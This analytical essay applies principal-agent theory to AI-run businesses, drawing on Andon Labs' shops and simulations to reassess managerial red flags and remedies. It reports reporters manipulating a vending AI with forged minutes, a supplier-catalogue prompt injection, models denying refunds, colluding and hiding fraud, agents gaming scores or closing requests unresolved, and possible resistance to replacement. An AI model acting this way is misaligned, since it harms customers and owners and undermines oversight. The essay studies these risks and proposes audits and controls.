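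The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, also with an AI chief executive. The purchases included a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters persuaded the machine to give away its entire inventory. The *Journal*'s own story reports that when the chief executive tried to stop the giveaways, a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended its authority, and the AI eventually accepted them. Human executives who want to keep their power would usually consult a lawyer before surrendering it because of an unfamiliar document.

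By the middle of 2026, Andon Labs had expanded from that first vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The best documented is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on April 10 under an AI manager called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to run the shop at a profit. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired two sales assistants.

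The shop has not done well. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*, describes shelves of granola bars, candles in every size and scent, and books about mushrooms. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers.

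Luna overinvested in candles in the sense that its owners would have preferred fewer. If a private benefit had caused this, Luna should also have overdone other things that enlarge a manager's domain, such as staffing. Instead, it at first scheduled too few people for busy weekends, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Errors in both directions suggest poor judgment about V rather than a taste for size. Luna's application for credit is weak evidence of an appetite for resources, since most new shops with little revenue would apply too. The shrinking balance is also weak evidence. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if the rent came out of Luna's account, it was almost as large as the whole decline.

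An AI manager called Mona ordered 120 eggs for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

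Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* mentions that Mona accepted a loss on an event for "strategic exposure". Managers have justified many vanity projects in similar words. But a new café may sensibly pay for publicity, and we can't tell from a single event whether the decision reflected a desire for prominence, ordinary marketing, or only wording borrowed from managers.

The shops therefore failed mainly because their AI managers were too generous and made mistakes. This is only modest evidence against the idea that running a business is enough to bring out an executive's ambition, because these managers had little discretion. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and people had to approve many of Luna's decisions. One store assistant told a reporter that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Machlup would have pointed out that a manager in that position has few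 chances to build an empire.

Claude models cheated simulated customers of their refunds, yet gave real customers free merchandise. Differences between the settings may partly explain this. The models in the shops were mostly older or less capable than those that misbehaved most in the Arena, and they were told to generate profits, which is a milder instruction than to do whatever it takes. The shops also had people who kept asking for things. A model trained to oblige users will tend to give in to them, but it has little reason to please anyone in a vending simulation.

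### Misconduct for the firm and against it

When these models did behave badly, they usually harmed someone outside the business. Suppliers lost money to false quotes, customers went without refunds, and cartels raised prices. Studies that gave models a company to protect found the same pattern. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, telling models to maximize profitability made them more lenient about ambiguous safety and compliance warnings. In a study published in April 2026, Rivasseau and Fung found that some models concealed fraud for a company's benefit.

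Agency theory worries about the opposite. Its typical manager takes something from the owners for himself, and outsiders may not be affected at all. The earlier investment example and an unpaid refund of $10 show how differently the gains and losses fall:

| Decision | Owners | Customers | Manager's private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a valid $10 refund | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Invest 12 instead of 10, with b = 4 | −4 | 0 | +8 |

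A model that refuses the refund is, if anything, too faithful an agent of its owners, in the economic sense. Closer monitoring by the owners or a tighter link between its goal and theirs would not help the customer, and might make matters worse. A limit in the instructions does seem to help. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test cited by TechRepublic, an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. This is what one would expect if the conduct comes from an assigned objective.

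The two kinds of misconduct are harder to tell apart in people. A sales director who fixes prices breaks the law on the company's behalf, but he may do it to earn a bonus or keep his job. In the Arena, the only comparable stake is the threat of shutdown, which comes from the instructions, and Vending-Bench 2 rewards only the bank balance. Price fixing by a model is therefore much weaker evidence of a managerial motive than price fixing by a sales director.

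Misconduct on the firm's behalf can also hurt the firm. Suppose a cartel adds 30 to this year's profit and brings an expected fine of 50 next year. The owners can expect to lose 20, but a model judged on its balance in December should join, because the fine falls outside its objective, just as the cost of capital fell outside accounting profit. Counting the fine against the model's score would help show whether anything else is driving it. A model that serves its assigned objective should then leave the cartel, while one that values dominance for its own sake might stay and accept the loss. There is a hint that Opus 4.8 would leave, since when it declined to collude, it was usually because it thought the simulation might punish it.

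## What this means for warning signs in AI-run firms

Shareholders can't observe what a chief executive wants, so they look for red flags, such as hoarded cash or overpriced acquisitions, that economists take as evidence that managers serve themselves. A red flag is informative because a loyal manager would seldom have a reason to produce it. In an AI-run firm, where AI agents make most operating and investment decisions, a loyal manager may have several reasons to produce one.

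The same warning signs can also show that a firm is using money in ways that don't benefit its owners, whatever the manager's reasons. Owners rarely need to separate evidence of a motive from evidence of a loss when the manager is human, but when the manager is a model, a warning sign can be good evidence of a loss and poor evidence of a motive.

### Six red flags

| Red flag | Human motive | If models inherit the motive | If it is shallow or absent | If the task or training drives expansion |
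|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained cash without projects | Power, freedom from investors' scrutiny | Model resists paying out even when asked | Model pays out when asked | Model hoards if cash raises its score or protects its goal |
| Acquisitions that lose value | Status, a larger domain | Model looks for targets and overpays | Model overpays if someone persuasive proposes a deal | Model buys whatever raises the assigned figure |
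| Staff or computing growing faster than output | Status, more posts to promote people into | Model prefers people to equally useful software | Model grows if its divisions ask | Model adds computing because training rewarded thoroughness |
| Padded budgets | Slack, an easier life | Model keeps the surplus | Model may ask high but returns the surplus | Model pads if missing a target is worse than overspending |
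| Entrenchment | Job security | Model obstructs its replacement | Model hands over when told | Model obstructs if replacement would interrupt the task |
| Perquisites | Comfort, status | Model buys trappings it cannot use | None | None, unless training favors certain suppliers |

Retained cash is a less reliable warning sign in AI-run firms than in human-run ones. In Jensen's free cash flow theory, it is a warning sign because human managers lose power when they pay out a surplus. But an owner may tell a model to maximize a bank balance, as Vending-Bench does, and a loyal model with that goal should keep every dollar. The owner can fix this by counting dividends toward the goal. A model pursuing only that goal would then have no reason to keep cash in the firm rather than pay it to the owner. If it still kept giving reasons to delay payment, the owner should be suspicious. Low cash isn't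 reassuring either, since most of the AI finance chiefs in the simulated lender ran out of money.

When a model runs a firm, a bad acquisition can have causes other than vanity, which is what it usually suggests. Suppose a target has yearly revenue of 50 and costs 100, but is worth only 80 to the buyer's owners. Buying it would destroy 20 of value. An executive who wants a bigger company would buy it. A loyal model told to maximize revenue would too, and a compliant model might if its head of strategy argued well for the deal. A football club with little revenue would be a better test of vanity, because it might tempt an executive who wants attention but gives the revenue maximizer no reason to buy.

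Headcount is a less useful warning sign when the staff are AI agents, because a model can start a hundred copies of itself for an hour and then stop them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* that AutoGPT, a rudimentary early AI agent, could already create other agents to help with its tasks. Owners should therefore compare output with total spending on people and computing. Excess computing is more likely to reflect training than ambition, since post-training can reward a model for checking its work repeatedly. A model that had absorbed executives' wish for status would probably seek a large department rather than server time, because large departments are what bring status in human text.

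Adding AI agents can do harm even if each one is cheap to run, because some of what the owner intended can be lost at each handoff. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume a loss of 3 percent per handoff and calculate that about 14 percent is lost after five handoffs and about 26 percent after ten.

Managers pad budgets partly out of custom. Those who expect head office to cut every request ask for more than they need, and a model that has learned from their memos may do the same without wanting the surplus. How the model uses the surplus is therefore better evidence of its motive than the request is. In the earlier example of a job that costs 100, a model that asks for 115 and then returns the unspent 15 has copied only the habit of padding. A model that finds a use for the 15 in its own division has something closer to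 the managers' motive.

Outsiders can inflate a firm's costs too. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI agent that buys supplies and may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The accounts would look like those of a purchasing manager who takes kickbacks, though the agent gained nothing.

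Executives entrench themselves to keep their jobs, for example by making takeovers harder. A model may resist replacement only because it has a task to finish, in which case letting its successor finish the task should end the resistance. A firm can also become dependent on a model that doesn't resist replacement. Replacing a model that has written every procedure and supplier file for three years will be expensive. Kolt notes that shutting down AI agents in high-stakes settings can cause large losses. The company that sells the model benefits from this dependence, so the firm's owners should examine that company's incentives as well as the model's behavior.

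Perks such as corporate jets should nearly disappear, because a model has no use for them. If a model furnished a grand office for its chief executive without being instructed to impress visitors, it would most likely be imitating human managers, since neither a financial goal nor ordinary training would give it a reason to do so.

But someone other than the AI manager may enjoy the perquisites. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an AI agent may serve without its user knowing. An AI manager that bought computing from its own developer at inflated prices would give the developer a perquisite at the owners' expense.

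### How far a flag should raise suspicion

An example with invented numbers shows how the evidence weakens. Suppose 10 percent of human-run firms have self-serving managers, and that staff grows rapidly in 60 percent of those firms and in 20 percent of firms with loyal managers. Out of 1,000 firms, 240 would then have rapid staff growth, 60 with self-serving managers and 180 with loyal ones. An owner who sees rapid staff growth should therefore raise the probability of a self-serving manager from 10 percent to 60/240, or 25 percent.

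Now suppose that AI agents run the firms and that the owners have told them to grow. Half of the loyal firms now show the flag. That makes 450 loyal firms with the flag, alongside the same 60 self-serving ones, so the probability that a flagged firm is self-serving rises only to 60/510, or about 12 percent. The flag has lost most of its value even though the self-serving models behave just as the self-serving people did.

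Instructions can also make a flag more informative. If the owners have told the model to keep the staff small and pay out any surplus, perhaps only 5 percent of loyal firms will show rapid growth. Rapid growth should then raise suspicion to 57 percent. Owners can't look up a human executive's real aims, but they can read a model's instructions, and should do so before interpreting any flag.

| Invented case, starting from 10% suspicion | Self-serving firms with the flag | Loyal firms with the flag | Suspicion if the flag appears | Suspicion if it does not |
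|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run firm, rapid growth | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| AI-run firm told to grow, rapid growth | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| AI-run firm told to stay small, rapid growth | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
| AI-run firm, executive perquisites | 10% | 0.5% | 69% | 9% |

The last row shows why a rare warning sign can be strong evidence even though its absence is almost uninformative. Few self-serving models would buy perquisites, so not seeing such purchases barely lowers the probability that a model is self-serving.

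Combining several flags helps less in AI-run firms than in human-run ones. In the human-run case, a second, independent flag with the same rates would raise suspicion from 25 to 50 percent. In firms told to grow, it would raise suspicion only from 12 to 14 percent, and even that overstates the increase, because a single instruction to grow can produce both flags.

Comparisons with competitors also become harder to interpret. If most firms in an industry use the same model and it hoards cash, none of them will look unusual. But if investigators find that a model put its own interests ahead of the owners' at one firm, the owners of every other firm that uses it have reason to worry. One bad human executive is much weaker evidence about executives at other firms, because they are different people.

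The absence of a warning sign can be falsely reassuring if models go wrong in ways that people do not. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an AI agent that diverts some of a firm's computing to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem that the evaluation was meant to measure. The agent does this to raise a score that the owners don't value, and it may never hire an unnecessary employee or buy another company.

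Suppose that of 1,000 AI-run firms, 100 have models with a human-like motive, 100 have models that chase such a score, and 800 have loyal models. Rapid growth appears in 60 percent of the first group, 15 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. The firms without rapid growth then include 40 with a human-like motive, 85 with score-chasing models and 640 with loyal models. If a firm is not growing rapidly, the probability of a human-like motive falls from 10 to 5 percent, but the probability of score-chasing rises from 10 to 11 percent. The probability that a firm has either problem falls only from 20 to 16 percent.

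### The case for keeping the flags

A bad acquisition costs the owners the same whether the manager was vain, obedient or mistaken. A defender of the warning signs could therefore argue that they measure how much of the firm's resources is not serving the owners' purposes, whatever the manager's motive.

Pinter gives this defense a formal basis. In his model, the AI agent values both the firm's profit and its own score. It divides a fixed amount of computing, A, between useful work and a diverted amount, d, to maximize

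m × profit(A − d) + score(d)

Here m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide disaster. Suppose that A is 10, m is 1, profit is 24 times the square root of useful computing, and the score is 8 × ln(1 + d). The AI agent diverts 1 unit of computing, the point where one more unit would add about 4 to either profit or the score. Profit is then 72, compared with about 76 if the agent had diverted nothing. The owners lose profit as they would under a manager with a private benefit, even though the AI agent wants no status, comfort or power.

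Pinter also finds that markets partly restrain this behavior. When AI agents divert computing, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful computing becomes more profitable. But diversion makes the disaster more likely, and a disaster reduces profits without reducing the score. In the example, if m fell to 0.5, the AI agent would divert about 2.6 units instead of 1. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied fairly little diversion, but these were judgments, not measurements of real firms.

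Computing use that grows faster than output is the warning sign this defense supports best, because it measures diversion almost directly. But it requires a measure of output that the model can't manipulate. Darapaneni and colleagues mention an AI agent that is told to resolve customers' requests quickly and closes them unresolved. If closed requests counted as output, the agent's output per unit of computing would look excellent.

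Padded budgets and bad acquisitions are also still warning signs in AI-run firms, provided that someone other than the model can estimate the right cost or price. Owners should judge an acquisition on what the firm knew when it bought, because a sensible purchase can still lose money. For perquisites, the warning sign is now spending with no business use, including overpayments to the model's developer.

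Retained cash is only a partial warning sign in an AI-run firm, because the money is still there and the owners can recover it. If they could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, 100 of idle cash costs them 4 a year, far less than a bad acquisition of the same size would. The larger danger is what the model might do with the cash later.

Entrenchment takes no resources from the owners, so this defense doesn't cover it. But it is still dangerous and worth watching for, whatever the model's motives, because owners who can't replace a model lose their means of correcting anything else wrong with it.

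I think the defense gives owners a good reason to keep checking most of these flags, but they also need to know what caused a problem before they can choose a remedy. In the earlier example, a model told to maximize revenue cost its owners 25 by overinvesting. A flag could reveal that loss, but if the owners replaced the model and gave its successor the same instruction, they would lose 25 again.

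### Which remedies depend on a motive

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish between two parts of any arrangement for controlling an agent in the economic sense. A decision rule, such as a spending cap, limits what can happen. A transfer rule, such as a bonus, assigns payments, rewards or penalties, which change what the agent prefers to do.

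A gold mine example illustrates transfer rules. The mine's owner can't see how hard an employee works. At a fixed wage, the employee shirks and the owner expects to earn $1,000. Because the employee wants money, a $100 bonus paid only if the employee finds gold makes hard work worthwhile and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

Pay and share ownership are therefore poor incentives for models. Kolt argues that lawyers and economists usually design incentives around people's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, though he reports limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own. Even where such interests exist, they may not include money. Developers could train a model to value its own wealth, but Kolt warns that this might backfire, citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that it would create the conflict of interest that agency law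 tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which a bonus would not fix.

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives. They argue that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimize objectives, so economists' assumption that agents maximize something may fit AI agents better than it fits people. Hadfield and Koh agree that AI agents are optimizers and note that language models learned from economics textbooks, but they resist the conclusion that economists can simply relabel their existing models of people. They stress that we can't be sure what AI agents optimize. This objection seems decisive for pay, because a bonus changes a maximizer's behavior only if the bonus is part of what it maximizes. In the election game described earlier, a salary led several models to offer more deals, but the prompt had told them to maximize their earnings.

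*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the best case that material incentives could still work. It considers corporations run by AI and observes that almost any goal requires resources. Corporations that waste their money and computing will eventually run out and disappear, while those that survive will tend to pursue coherent goals. Outsiders who control resources therefore have leverage over these corporations. An owner could use this instrumental motive by offering a larger computing budget in return for good results, and a model might respond without caring about wealth for its own sake. But the offer would work only on a model with a goal that extra computing serves, and it would give that model more means to pursue the goal.

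The threat of dismissal deters managers only if they want to keep their jobs, but replacing a bad manager helps whether or not the manager feared it. Su assumes that a model can behave as if it values the future when its software gives it memory, a term of service and a suitable role, but doesn't claim that the model cares about continuing. Owners could test whether a threat of replacement works on their model, but they shouldn't assume that it does. Pinter suggests that firms' ability to switch between AI providers could become another source of discipline, though weaknesses common to several providers would limit it.

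Fines and damage to reputation may work better on the companies that produce the models than on the models themselves, because the incentives would then act on people with interests of their own, as agency theory assumes. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations and could train AI agents to take reputation into account.

Audits, spending limits and payout rules work whether or not an AI agent has motives. Darapaneni and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the stronger premise that an AI agent has no interests of its own. The owners can still lose money because their instructions are incomplete, the agent relies on information they never see, and they observe its results but not its reasoning. Incentive pay fixes none of these problems, so the remaining safeguards are human review and built-in limits.

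Review costs money, so owners have to decide how much to do. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

c(1 − s) + hs(1 + βs)

where s is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread. Suppose a review costs $10 and β is 1.5. If the expected harm is $3, the owners should review about 22 percent of actions. If it is $8, they should review about 92 percent, and at $10 or more they should review everything. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real firm, as the book acknowledges, but the formula shows that the right amount of review depends on harm and on how errors spread, without any reference to motive.

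Kolt doubts that human review can keep up with AI agents that work very fast and make decisions that are hard to evaluate. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they may fail in similar ways. He also notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. Pinter finds that when every firm verifies more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the reduction in diversion. In his model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off.

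Spending limits prevent some losses, but they have to match the way losses occur. In the supplier example, forty orders could total 2 million rupees without any order exceeding the 50,000 limit. A monthly ceiling or a rule requiring two independent price quotes would have stopped the purchases sooner.

A payout rule could require the firm to pay the owners any cash above 20 at the end of each quarter unless they approve a project. This would remove the surplus whether the model was keeping it for power, for safety or for a higher score. The model might respond by spending the surplus just before the deadline, so the rule also needs a spending limit. A rush of pointless purchases would suggest that the model wanted a bigger firm, because a model that only wanted a large bank balance would gain nothing by spending the money first.

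Debt, Jensen's main remedy, depends only partly on the manager's motives. Its fixed payments would constrain a model just as a payout rule does. But debt also works by frightening managers, who may lose their jobs if the firm defaults, and a model may not have that fear.

### Checks suited to each explanation

Rauba and colleagues ask how designers could make unusual outputs or behavior trigger an audit automatically. In an AI-run firm, red flags could trigger an investigation into their cause. Kolt notes that AI agents can record their activities automatically and in detail, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, an investigator could give a copy of the model the same accounts, e-mails and proposals it had before a doubtful decision, then change one thing and see whether it decides differently. The copy should have no access to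 real money.

The easiest check is to compare spending with the written objective, which tests whether the model was only following instructions. In the earlier example, a model that only follows an instruction to maximize accounting profit invests 12, although 10 is best for the owners. If the firm has invested 15, the instruction explains 2 of the 5 excess units and leaves 3 unexplained. The investigator should read the whole prompt, including any memory files, because a strategy document from last year may contain an instruction to grow that the owners have forgotten.

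Changing the model's title from "chief executive" to "trustee", as in the earlier table of predictions, tests for an inherited motive. Su's framework suggests also varying how long the model is told it will serve, since a model told it will stay might invest differently from one told it will leave. Each version needs many runs, as in the earlier tests of depth.

Giving different models the same job tests for trained-in habits. If one developer's model invests more than the others on identical information, its post-training is a likely cause. If they all invest too much, the cause could be the instruction, misleading information or something all the models learned from similar human text, so agreement among models doesn't show that their decision is right.

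Suppose the model that invested 15 as chief executive invests 13 as a trustee, and other models invest 12 as trustees under the same instruction. The role then accounts for 2 of the 5 excess units, the particular model for 1 and the instruction for 2. This division assumes that the effects add up, so the investigator should also test the other models as chief executives. If they invest 14, the role adds 2 for them as well. The owners could then remove the excess by rewriting the objective, changing the role and replacing the model. If they could make only one of these changes, rewriting the objective would remove as much of the excess as changing the role and would not depend on how a model responds to a title.
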